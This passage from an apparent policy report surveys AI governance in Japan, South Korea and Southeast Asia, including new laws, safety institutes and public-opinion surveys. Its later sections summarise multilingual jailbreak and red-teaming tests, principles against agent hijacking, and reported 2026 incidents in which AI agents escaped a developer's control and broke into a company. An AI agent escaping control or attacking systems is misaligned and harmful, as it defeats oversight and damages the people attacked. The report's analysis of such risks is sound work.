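Several Indian experts want more work on frontier risk than the summit's declaration suggests. Ravindran's committee called for scenario planning, simulation exercises and research on future AI capabilities, and said that India may need new laws as capabilities grow. It noted that some experts expect AI to outperform humans in fields such as scientific research within a decade, and asked what this would mean for governance. Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India look for ways to advance safety at the Geneva summit. These researchers write about preparation, testing and oversight, and say little about extinction. They also tend to present safety as a way to build trust in AI and so increase its use, which gives them less reason than Western campaigners to see safety and access as conflicting goals.

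There is very little evidence of how other South Asian governments see the risk of exclusion. Bangladesh, Bhutan, Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka all endorsed the New Delhi declaration, though none had signed the Bletchley declaration. This fits the idea that a text about access appeals more to small or poor countries than one about frontier models. But Britain invited far fewer countries than India did, and endorsing a text that both the United States and China could sign is weak evidence of a government's priorities. Pakistan and Afghanistan are missing from the Indian embassy's list of 87 countries, which is slightly shorter than the final count. Pakistan's poor relations with India could explain its absence just as well as any disagreement about AI.

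## Japan and South Korea: slow adoption and lost trust as risks

Officials in Japan and South Korea worry that their countries will use too little AI, partly because people don't trust it. Both countries have ageing populations and depend heavily on trade, so companies that run short of workers could lose business to foreign competitors that automate sooner. Simanjuntak finds that governments across Asia treat trustworthiness as a prerequisite for AI adoption.

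This problem differs from the exclusion that concerns Indian officials. The Santali-speaking farmer had no model that worked in her language. A factory owner in Nagoya can buy several good systems that work in Japanese, but may ignore them because he sees no use for them or expects them to make mistakes. Subsidised computing power, India's main remedy, would do little for him. Japan and South Korea also have the engineers, money and chip industries to build AI themselves.

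### The cost of not using AI

In July 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office presented figures to support its case for faster adoption. Outside Tokyo, the working-age population has fallen by roughly 15 million people, or about a fifth, in 30 years. Real wages per person rose by about 3% over that time, compared with about 50% in the United States. The office cited an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working hours, equivalent to about 12 million workers. Those savings are only potential, and they may not come where workers are scarce. An insurer in Tokyo could need fewer clerks while a rural care home still can't find nurses.

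Adoption can also conflict with Japan's aim of limiting its digital trade deficit. 鶴岡 (2025), in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, an economy ministry presentation, put that deficit at 6.7 trillion yen in 2024 and warned that complete reliance on foreign AI would widen it. A factory owner who subscribes to an American chatbot, for example, increases both adoption and the deficit. This helps explain why Tokyo wants Japanese companies to build AI as well as use it.

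Distrust is only one cause of slow adoption. In a September 2025 lecture, Shoji Watanabe said Japanese organisations lag because they don't see the benefits, fear malfunctions, and employ few IT specialists. Better safety rules would address only the fear of malfunctions.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's government leaned towards strong regulation in early 2024, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. But by December its advisers on the AI Strategy Council, which Matsuo chaired, had adopted a report recommending legal restrictions only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily, according to the news agency Jiji Press.

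Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The Government of Japan's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* gives two reasons for it: Japan "is lagging behind in AI development and use", and many citizens are concerned about AI.

Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025, official translation) sets few duties for companies. Under Article 7, businesses must try to become more efficient through "active utilization" of AI, which makes AI use a goal of the law. They must also cooperate with government measures. The government writes guidelines (Article 13) and studies cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights (Article 16). It can then give companies guidance and advice.

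The Act contains no fines. Older laws on crime, personal data and copyright still apply, so a company that leaks job applicants' files could face penalties. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that, according to parliamentary discussions, the Act should apply to foreign companies too.

The Act also requires a basic plan, which the Cabinet first adopted in December 2025. The Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) sets the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It states that AI's risks "understandably cause public anxiety", and that addressing them would encourage people to try AI. *Trustworthy AI Is the Goal in the Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Tanabe, 2026) compares the plan with the OECD's AI principles and finds that the plan's idea of trustworthy AI puts most weight on human-centred values, fairness, robustness and safety.

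The Cabinet replaced the plan after seven months. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2026) reported that 180,000 government employees were adopting AI, but that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment. Ministers want organisations to adopt a spirit of "trying first".

### The Hiroshima Process and Japan's AI Safety Institute

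Japan has dealt with the most advanced models mainly through diplomacy. It launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 while chairing the G7, a group of rich democracies. The process led to a voluntary code of conduct, in which the G7 asks developers of advanced AI to look for dangers such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking and models that copy themselves. Japan also gathers support for the process through a wider "Friends Group" of countries.

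The process also influenced Japanese law. The AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, the council and study group that prepared the Act, recommended that the state's guidelines for companies follow the process. Japan had a text on extreme risks before it had an AI law, but companies could ignore both without being fined.

Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), founded in 2024, evaluates models and writes guidance. In the first basic plan, the Cabinet promised to double AISI's staff immediately. It used Britain's institute as the benchmark, which has about 200 people and a budget of about £100 million. In the second plan, the government told AISI to assess the hacking abilities of AI models, evaluate frontier AI for threats to national security, and collect information on incidents and vulnerabilities. AISI is also to help write guidelines for AI agents.

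These are mostly plans for what AISI should do. In December 2025, Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party called for developers around the world to entrust their frontier models to AISI for testing before release. The party expected AISI to rely on other institutes at first. Ministers have since sought access to the newest models through agreements with developers and foreign governments, according to the South Korean newspaper Asia Today. Such agreements help only if the developer of a dangerous model is willing to share it.

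### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea chose binding duties in its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The government presents the act as a way to encourage adoption while securing public trust, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the purpose clause combines human rights and dignity with national competitiveness.

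"High-impact" AI means systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in ten areas listed in the Act, including nuclear facilities, drinking water, medical devices, loans and hiring. The president can add more areas by decree. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), operators must explain the system's results and main criteria, protect users, let people supervise and intervene, keep records, and try to assess the effect on basic rights before offering the product. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that public agencies must give preference to systems that have had such an assessment.

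Article 32 sets separate duties for developers of "high-performance" AI, meaning systems trained with a total of at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They submit the results to the science minister, according to the Brussels think tank ECIPE.

South Korea's threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computing used to train a model, which is a poor guide to what the model can do. It would not have covered the Chinese model GLM-5.3, despite that model's hacking abilities, because its training took less computing. The EU presumes "systemic risk" at a tenth of South Korea's threshold.

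Fines can reach 30 million won (about $20,400). Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* that the government will hold off on both fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year. Large foreign providers must appoint a local representative. OpenAI and Google met the criteria when the law took effect, according to *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2026).

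The Act also provides a legal basis for the country's AI Safety Institute, which the government opened in November 2024. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that the science ministry runs the institute and enforces the Act. Because developers of high-performance AI must report to the science minister, the institute could in principle check their risk assessments. But the ministry is also responsible for promoting the AI industry, so it has a reason to avoid findings that would delay a South Korean product.

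### A hiring tool and a very large model

Suppose a start-up in Busan sells software that scores job applicants from recorded interviews, and a shipping company uses it in South Korea and Japan. Suppose also that an American developer offers a chatbot in both countries, using a model it trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The table shows the main duties under the two countries' AI laws as of November 2026.

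| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | Cooperate with government measures; voluntary guidelines | Tell users that it relies on AI; explain results; protect users; allow human supervision; keep records; try to assess effects on rights |
| Very large model | Same as the hiring tool | Assess and reduce risks; monitor incidents; report to the minister; label realistic AI content |
| Fines under the AI law | None | Up to 30 million won, after the grace period |

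Japan's Act does not distinguish between the two products. South Korea regulates the hiring tool because of what people use it for, and the chatbot's model because of how much computing was used to train it. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall into both classes. A general model of this size would be subject to both sets of duties if its developer also sold it as a hiring service.

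The South Korean duties apply to businesses that develop AI or provide it in products and services. They clearly cover the start-up, but may not cover the shipping company, which only uses the tool on its own applicants. If the company also used the software to assign shifts, the hiring entry on the high-impact list might not cover that use. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes a bill that would add such uses to the list.

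### Whether light rules build trust

The two governments argue that some rules are necessary because people avoid AI they distrust, but that heavy rules would deter companies from building or using it. On this view, light rules should lead to more adoption than strict rules or none. Japan's ruling party, the 自由民主党, called for a shift from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust" in its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026).

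The argument is plausible, but its weakest step is assuming that light rules reassure people. A customer who learns that nobody enforces a rule may trust AI less. One serious scandal could also undo years of reassurance. Japan's widening adoption gap does not settle whether the argument is right, because the Act was in force for only part of 2025.

South Korean civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent" when the draft decree came out, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) reports. They objected that the safety duties covered too few systems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes documents in which the ministry sought a grace period with an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". If the hiring tool unfairly rejected an applicant this year, probably nobody would investigate.

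In a survey of 101 AI start-ups by South Korea's Startup Alliance, 98% had no system for complying with the country's new AI law, and nearly half said they were unfamiliar with its details. Mok (2026) cites these results in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* and argues that the country legislated too early. Start-ups complain that the law's wording is vague. The government can take up to 60 days to confirm whether a product is high-impact, which could delay a launch.

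The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to enforce them flexibly (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). It also planned a support desk for companies. This is a reasonable answer for a start-up with ten employees, but less convincing for OpenAI or Google, which have lawyers and already have to follow EU rules.

In Japan, some of the sharpest criticism came from a government working group on the law, whose seven members include law professors, a computer scientist and business representatives. At its first meeting, on 28 October 2026, members said that Article 16 works in some cases but not others. It covers rights violations that have already happened, so it is unclear whether officials could demand a report when harm is only likely. One member noted that no rules cover the development and testing of models. 日本時事新聞's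 *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports these remarks from the official summary, which doesn't name the speakers.

These objections are serious from a safety point of view. The hiring tool harms people one at a time, so officials can study complaints and correct it, but if a model helps someone make a pathogen, there may be no time for advice.

### Catastrophic risk in the official texts

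The harms named in Japan's Act are crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. In the first basic plan's summary of risks, ministers added bias, false output, excessive dependence and cyberattacks, among others. By July 2026 they were also concerned about chains of malfunctions that cause large-scale failures and about AI agents that find vulnerabilities and attack on their own. They promised to improve the response to terrorism that uses chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials. Neither the Act nor these summaries of risk mention human extinction.

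South Korea's high-impact list covers AI that helps to run some facilities whose failure could kill many people, such as nuclear plants and water works, but it does not cover AI that helps an attacker sabotage them. Article 32 could cover such misuse because it requires developers of systems above the computing threshold to look for risks in general. The Act excludes national defence and security, for which the government plans separate legislation.

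### New rules after the incidents of 2026

Japan had begun to doubt voluntary rules before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Asia Today, the direct trigger was Anthropic's release of Mythos in April 2026, because of the model's hacking abilities. Ministers approved the second basic plan on 14 July and promised to keep reviewing the AI Act.

In an outline of 18 November, described in 日本時事新聞, the working group's officials proposed that providers of highly capable AI be required by law to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could issue recommendations and orders. The outline covers AI that people might misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism, as well as AI that behaves unexpectedly and causes serious disruption. It also records that some companies had refused to cooperate with inquiries under Article 16. This is strong evidence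 against relying on goodwill, though the officials did not name the companies.

In the example, new duties would probably apply only to the very large model. The officials want to cover AI that could play a central part in such harm and that enough people in Japan use, wherever its developer is based. They have not yet decided how capable the AI must be to be covered. They are considering exempting low-risk products with a narrow purpose, which would probably include the hiring tool.

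Under the proposed "indirect" penalties, a developer would be punished for refusing to report to the Japanese government or obey it, but not for skipping safety tests alone. This protects companies from fines over vague duties and should make them answer officials' questions. However, it would do little to punish a developer whose model caused a disaster before the government had asked about it.

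Companies disagreed about the plan. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for frontier developers. It also asked that reports under the Hiroshima Process count towards the new reporting duty. Google warned against rigid rules and opposed duties that apply before release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, wanted the rules to cover foreign providers equally, since otherwise the burden would fall on companies in Japan.

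A government panel presented the outline of a bill on 27 November, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*. The Chinese news site IT之家, citing the agency Kyodo, says the bill aims to deal with threats such as *shikong* (loss of control). The bill had yet to reach parliament, so the 2025 law still applied. Even the outline of 18 November kept the argument for adoption. It rejected regulating the development and use of AI as such, and stated that the policy of promoting AI did not need to change.

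South Korea has changed less. In September the state internet security agency said it was drafting security guidelines for AI agents. *South Korea to develop strict security guidelines for autonomous AI agents* (The News International, 2026) links the guidelines to a surge in incidents with rogue agents, and *Südkorea macht Regeln für autonome KI-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes them as a planned checklist for companies that deploy agents. Members of the National Assembly have proposed stronger measures. A bill of 3 August would let the state designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies set the limits of an agent's permissions in advance, but it dates from 25 June, before the July break-in.

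On 6 November South Korea's national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should generally amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports that the committee is also setting up a task force on superintelligence. By June 2027 the task force is supposed to find ten ways to strengthen the national AI plan for an age of superintelligence, a subject that South Korea's AI law barely covers.

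The committee would still support quick legislation if AI misuse posed a real danger to people's lives, bodies or basic rights and existing laws could not deal with it, but only once that danger had materialised. Waiting is reasonable for deepfakes and unfair hiring, where early cases give lawmakers time to act, but much riskier for engineered pathogens, because the first case could be catastrophic.

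## Southeast Asia and dependence on imported AI

Most governments in Southeast Asia rely on AI that they cannot easily check. Foreign companies build the systems, test them mainly in other languages, and can change or withdraw them. This dependence is a risk when a government has few means to inspect or correct the systems it uses.

Suppose a health office in southern Laos uses an American language model to sort patients' messages by urgency. After the developer updates it, the model misreads a common Lao phrase for chest pain. The staff can't examine the model and don't have time to test every update in Lao, so patients with heart trouble wait in the wrong queue until a nurse notices the pattern. The office can then only complain to the developer or stop using the product.

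The Santali-speaking farmer in India was excluded because no AI worked in her language. The Lao office has AI, but neither the office nor its government controls it. A cheaper subscription would only spread the faulty product to more clinics. The office needs people who can test the model in Lao, a law or contract that requires the developer to fix it, or another product to switch to.

Imported technology can be safe. Foreign regulators' checks on the airliners Laos imports protect Lao passengers, because an aircraft flies the same way in Laos as in France. Foreign tests are a weaker guarantee for language models, because a model that behaves well in English may behave differently in Lao.

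Buyers can also lose access to imported AI through no fault of their own. In 2026 the United States briefly blocked foreigners from some of Anthropic's models, and China drafted export licences for its most capable models. In *AI risks and governance in Southeast Asia*, a 2025 policy brief built around a 2021 opinion poll, Roupakia, Zhang and colleagues recommend developing AI locally to rely less on foreign systems. They also find that national policies in the region still need ways to override, repair or retire a faulty system.

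### The AI Safety Asia and Brookings study

*AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) examined AI safety policy in Timor-Leste and the ten countries that then belonged to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). AI Safety Asia, a non-profit, and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published the study in August 2025.

It draws on six roundtables between September 2024 and March 2025, with 29 invited panellists and more than 1,000 participants. At least one expert spoke for each country, though only Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore had their own sessions. Chua and colleagues added their own research and asked the panellists to review the country profiles. They acknowledge that the officials on the panels may have steered the discussion towards government policy.

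The study ranks what governments could do, by urgency and importance, rather than the risks themselves. Five actions score high on both:

- bringing every country up to a basic standard of AI governance;
- preparing for frontier AI;
- training specialists;
- making national rules compatible;
- gaining more say in international forums.

Chua and colleagues rate safety research as urgent but only moderately important for the region, and strategies for catastrophic risk as important but only moderately urgent. They rank frontier AI above catastrophic risk, which is less surprising given that they use "frontier AI" to include advanced chatbots and agents already in use, while their examples of catastrophic risk are extinction and the collapse of civilisation.

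The organisers also asked participants how a government should divide its resources between existential risks and societal ones, such as misinformation and job loss. Close to 70% favoured prioritising the societal risks. They had chosen to attend a discussion of AI safety, so they don't represent the public. The question was also about spending, so someone could take extinction seriously and still think Cambodia's money would do more good elsewhere.

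Chua and colleagues make ten recommendations. The four for ASEAN are to make national rules compatible instead of identical, deal pragmatically with outside powers, set up formal cooperation on AI safety, and agree on a common position on frontier and catastrophic risks. National governments should:

- start with cheap measures, such as adapting existing guidelines;
- include frontier AI in their risk management;
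- choose priorities that suit their readiness and strengths;
- carry out the policies they already have and collect better data;
- formalise how they make decisions on AI safety;
- take a larger part in international talks.

They also propose a regional task force on frontier and catastrophic risks. It would monitor new systems, rehearse for emergencies and pool experts, so that no government would have to do this alone.

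The study's advice on international talks directly addresses the region's dependence. A former minister told one roundtable that without a place in such talks, the region "can only hope to become an AI consumer". The study is less convincing when it praises the region's close cooperation with large technology companies. Malaysia, for example, enlisted Google to help set up a laboratory that develops recommendations on AI policy. A government that relies on a company's products should be wary of also relying on its advice about how to regulate them. Chua and colleagues recognise this danger and call for rules on conflicts of interest.

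### ASEAN's guides and Vietnam's law

ASEAN has so far relied on voluntary guidance. In *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026), ASEAN's secretary-general called the 2024 Guide on AI Governance and Ethics a baseline standard that balances AI's economic benefits against its risks. ASEAN added an expanded guide on generative AI in 2025, and a roadmap for responsible AI.

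These texts save small governments a lot of work. The 2024 guide includes a template for assessing an AI system's risks, and the roadmap gives different advice to countries at three levels of readiness. A working group in Brunei drafted national guidelines within three months, partly by borrowing from ASEAN's. But according to Chua and colleagues, ASEAN's policies did not yet cover AI agents or AGI as of mid-2025.

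ASEAN decides by consensus, and its members differ enormously. A 2024 index of responsible AI ranked Singapore 11th in the world and put Laos and Myanmar in the bottom 15%. A binding text all of them could accept would probably require very little, but a voluntary guide can't require an American developer to fix the Lao health office's model.

On 26 October 2025 ASEAN's member states adopted a declaration establishing an ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* describes as voluntary. The network's aims include training, research, sharing good practice and working with outside partners (US-ASEAN Business Council, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026*, 2025). The declaration left ministers to decide how the network would operate and who would pay for it (CADE, *ASEAN launches AI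 Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*). In January 2026 Malaysia announced that Kuala Lumpur would host the secretariat (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026).

The network could reduce dependence if its members tested AI together. Governments with only a few specialists each could check a popular model once in Burmese, Khmer and Lao, then share the results. The network's stated aims allow joint testing but do not commit any member to it.

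Vietnam's binding Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026 and is the first comprehensive AI law in force in Southeast Asia, according to Le (2026), in *Vietnam’s New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control*. It borrows heavily from the EU's AI Act. VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework* reports that providers must classify each system as high, medium or low risk before deploying it. The law covers foreign as well as domestic organisations (W.Media's *Vietnam’s new AI law comes into force* (2026)), so a foreign developer would have to classify a model like the Lao office's before offering it to a clinic in Da Nang.

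Unlike ASEAN's guides, Vietnam's AI law gives the country legal power over its suppliers. But a developer may put its own product in too low a risk category, and officials can prove this only if they are able to test the product. The law also exempts systems used only for defence, security or cryptography, according to The Shiv's *Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, so an imported surveillance system could fall outside it.

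It is still unclear whether Vietnam's new AI law replaces the AI provisions of an earlier law on digital technology. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam’s new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says those provisions still apply, while Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* says the new law replaces them. A Vietnamese official told Le that the new law is safer than South Korea's and promotes development as strongly as Japan's, but it is too early to tell whether he is right.

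### Fraud

AI-assisted fraud is already a problem in the region, but nobody knows how large it is. Chua and colleagues call Singapore "uniquely vulnerable" to it because the city is a financial centre moving quickly towards digital banking and cashless payment. They cite a Channel NewsAsia report that Singapore had the largest increase in identity fraud in the Asia-Pacific in 2024, driven by deepfakes.

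An increase in recorded fraud doesn't show how much of the fraud involved AI, and a country that detects more cases can look worse than one that misses them. Good figures are scarce worldwide, and Southeast Asian governments are poorly placed to collect them because several lack standardised statistics even on ordinary matters. ASEAN's network could do something useful at little expense by counting scams across the region and recording whether criminals used a cloned voice or face.

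### Weaker safeguards in regional languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a test of whether safeguards hold across languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the test, and institutes and government offices from Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and Britain took part.

The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 (27B), in English, Malay, Cantonese, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Telugu, Farsi, French and Kiswahili. They gave the models over 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model scored the answers and people checked them, which mattered because an AI scorer may also be less reliable in some languages.

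Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and the gap depended on the type of harm. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety rules, and stronger against breaches of intellectual property. In some languages, a model gave a warning and then the harmful instructions. In Malay and Cantonese, it sometimes mixed in words from similar languages.

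These results show a real but modest weakness. They come from two older models, and Malay was the only language tested that is native to Southeast Asia. Results could be much worse in Lao, Khmer and Burmese, since developers have far less text in those languages.

Translated prompts can also miss dangers that depend on local culture. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a prompt based on the stereotype that all Indonesians are Muslim. A leading safety filter let it through, and the model gave a harmful answer. Translating the prompt into perfect Indonesian would not have helped, because the filter didn't recognise the stereotype.

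In a 2025 challenge that Singapore organised, participants from nine countries tried to make AI systems misbehave in ten Asia-Pacific languages, and succeeded more often in regional languages than in English, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). A similar challenge in 2026, with participants from 14 countries, tested for leaks of private data and again found inadequate protection across languages, according to the web page for Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

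Local developers can correct some of this. *SEALGuard* (2025) describes a safety filter adapted from an existing multilingual model for Southeast Asian languages. It caught unsafe prompts better than existing filters, though a tool is likely to do well in a test its own developers designed. Singapore also funds SEA-LION, a family of open-weight language models that supports 13 regional languages. The Lao office could run such a model itself, so no supplier could change it without warning, but someone would still have to test it.

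### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's work goes well beyond language tests. According to The Decoder, more than 100 experts from eleven countries met there in April 2025 to agree on research priorities for general-purpose AI, and they intentionally left political questions aside. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which resulted from the meeting, groups the research into three areas.

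Risk assessment means finding out what a system might do, for example by testing it for dangerous abilities or studying whether people could lose control of it. Development means specifying what the system should do, building it to that specification and checking that it works. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when something goes wrong. In the Lao example, better assessment could have revealed the error before release, better development could have prevented it, and better control could have caught it before the nurse did. The three areas form layers of defence, so a failure in one need not cause harm.

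Because the experts left politics out, they did not settle who should see test results or who should pay for tests in small languages. Both questions matter a great deal to a state that can't run its own tests.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) updates an earlier version and follows a second meeting in May 2026. It adds societal resilience as a fourth area because the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough. Resilience includes repairing software flaws faster, reporting serious incidents and screening orders for synthetic DNA. It is especially relevant to countries that import AI, since they have little influence over how a model is trained but can prepare for its failures.

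The steering committee included Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhou Bowen from China, as well as Bengio and Tegmark. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei and officials from India, Japan, South Korea and Britain contributed. No government body from any other Southeast Asian country is on the list of contributors.

### Ten principles for AI agents

A companion report to the 2026 Consensus sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Suppose the Lao office also uses an agent to book appointments. The examples in the table are invented.

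| Stage | Principle | What it could mean for the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Least privilege | It can open the diary but not the medical records |
| Design | Traceable identity | Staff can see which agent made a booking, and for whom |
| Design | Auditability | It keeps a log that an investigator can follow |
| Testing | Validated deployment | Staff try it in Lao before patients use it |
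| Testing | Adversarial resilience | Hidden instructions in a message cannot hijack it |
| Testing | Multi-agent stability | It does not get into an endless exchange with a hospital's agent |
| Operation | Runtime assurance | Software checks its actions as it works |
| Operation | Interruptibility | A nurse can stop it at once |
| Operation | Legibility | Staff can understand what it is doing |
| Operation | Human oversight | A person decides the urgent cases |

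The office could follow several of these principles without seeing inside the model, such as by denying the agent access to medical records and keeping a person in charge of urgent cases. Protection against hijacking depends much more on the supplier. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that some of the practices are well established, but those for groups of agents and their supply chains are still being researched.

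Singapore and South Korea have jointly tested whether AI agents leak private data. Their institutes gave agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work. An agent could complete a task correctly and still mishandle the data, so a buyer who only checks that a booking agent makes the right appointments could miss a serious fault.

### Why Singapore works on frontier risk

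Money and skills explain much of the difference between Singapore and its neighbours. In 2024, Singapore's government chose a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI Safety Institute, with about US$37 million in funding. It was the only Southeast Asian member of the international network of such institutes when Chua and colleagues wrote. Myanmar is in a civil war, and Timor-Leste is still building basic services. The Philippines struggles to keep its specialists. One AI safety worker told a roundtable that an internship at an American or British organisation might pay $26 an hour, while a job at a large consulting firm in Manila pays about $4.

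Singapore also has more to gain from a reputation for safe AI, because it wants to be a trusted centre for data and finance. Its market is too small to give it influence over AI companies, unlike India's, but it can host meetings that both American and Chinese scientists attend. Commercial and diplomatic interests could explain its work on frontier risk, so that work is only weak evidence that its leaders fear human extinction. At home it mostly prefers voluntary frameworks to binding rules, although it bans digitally manipulated content in online election advertising.

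Singapore's neighbours benefit from its work, but they could also end up depending on Singapore. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises the ten-language test as "extractive collaboration". Kenya checked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but Singapore chose the models and built the tools, and Kenya had no documented right to repeat the test. The criticism is a little harsh, because both models were open-weight and Singapore's testing software is open-source, so Kenya could rerun the test if it had the computers and staff. It would be fairer to let partners choose some of the models, since the ones their hospitals use may not be the ones that interest Singapore.

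### Should basic capacity come first?

Many people in the region think governments should build basic capacity before they work on frontier safety. Gong and Khoo (2025), in *What AI Risks Concern Malaysia?*, urge better skills, rules and public awareness now, "without speculating about uncertain risks such as AI superintelligence". Chua and colleagues argue that governments with little money and few specialists must set priorities, and that even rich countries have not settled how to manage catastrophic risks. They add that laws on data protection and cybersecurity reduce harm today and will be needed for later measures. In the meantime, they suggest, ASEAN could monitor catastrophic risks on behalf of its members.

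This is sensible for risks that Laos can't affect, such as how an American laboratory trains its next model. It is more doubtful for cyberattacks and AI agents, which could reach countries with weak defences before they have built their capacity. Attackers can use an agent to try thousands of targets with little effort, so the badly protected ones are likely to be breached first, even if nobody singled them out. Casper and Mindermann report that new AI models have abruptly increased the number of flaws people find in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Someone has to repair each flaw on each computer, and a ministry with two technicians will be slow to do so. Open-weight models, which attackers can run without supervision, are only an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

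The weakest countries may not suffer first. Criminals are also drawn to wealth, which makes Singapore an attractive target, and the agents that escaped OpenAI's control in July 2026 attacked an American company. But a poor country would probably take longer to recover from a similar attack.

Supporters of building capacity first can reply that basic capacity is also the best defence against these attacks. Backups, timely software updates and trained staff help against both human attackers and AI agents. Casper and Mindermann support this point, writing that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. A cybersecurity course for Lao officials may therefore do more against dangerous agents than a Lao frontier research laboratory.

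The reply works well for ordinary attacks, but it doesn't justify leaving frontier AI until later. Training specialists takes years, while the tools available to attackers improve within months. Officials also need to know when those tools change, or they will prepare for outdated attacks. Singapore's institute could warn them, so they wouldn't have to test frontier models themselves. Singapore is due to chair ASEAN in 2027, which would be a good time to offer these warnings.

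## Whether attitudes in Asia differ, and whether culture explains it

Commentators often say that people in Asia fear AI less than Westerners do because of their religion or philosophy, which combines three claims: that people in Asia worry less about AI, that they worry about different things, and that culture is the cause. Each could be true without the others. An office worker in Seoul may be as worried as one in Chicago, but mainly about her job. A shopkeeper in Sichuan may be relaxed about AI because earlier technologies made him richer, whatever his religion or philosophy.

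### Do people in Asia worry less?

The market research company Ipsos asks people whether products and services that use AI make them excited and, separately, whether they make them nervous. Its AI Monitor (Ipsos, 2026) reports that 83% of respondents in China are excited, 79% in India, 77% in Thailand, 76% in Indonesia and 74% in South Korea, but only 36% in Australia and 40% in New Zealand.

People can be excited about AI and still worry about it. In India 63% are nervous and in Thailand 61%, not far below Australia's 67%. Japan differs from both groups because its people report relatively little excitement or nervousness, so an average of China and Japan would not describe either country accurately.

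Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives results for 25 countries, based on 28,333 interviews outside the United States and 5,023 within it. The last column of the table shows the share left over after adding up the published answers.

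| Country, 2025 | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |

In all four Asian countries in the table, the share of people who are mainly concerned is below the 25-country median of 34%. However, Japan's answers are almost identical to Germany's, so the gap between Japan and the United States is hardly a difference between Asia and the West. India's figure is low partly because some people had no opinion. Among Indians who answered, about 26% were mainly concerned, which is much closer to Japan's figure.

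Pew Research Center surveyed 37 countries in 2026, including 11 in East, South and Southeast Asia. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that a median of 37% were mainly concerned about AI. Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. The survey did not include China, so Pew's figures cannot confirm the enthusiasm that Ipsos found there.

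Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Pew's 2026 survey found 21% of South Koreans mainly excited about AI, while Ipsos found 74% excited in the same year. The results are compatible because another 61% told Pew they were equally excited and concerned.

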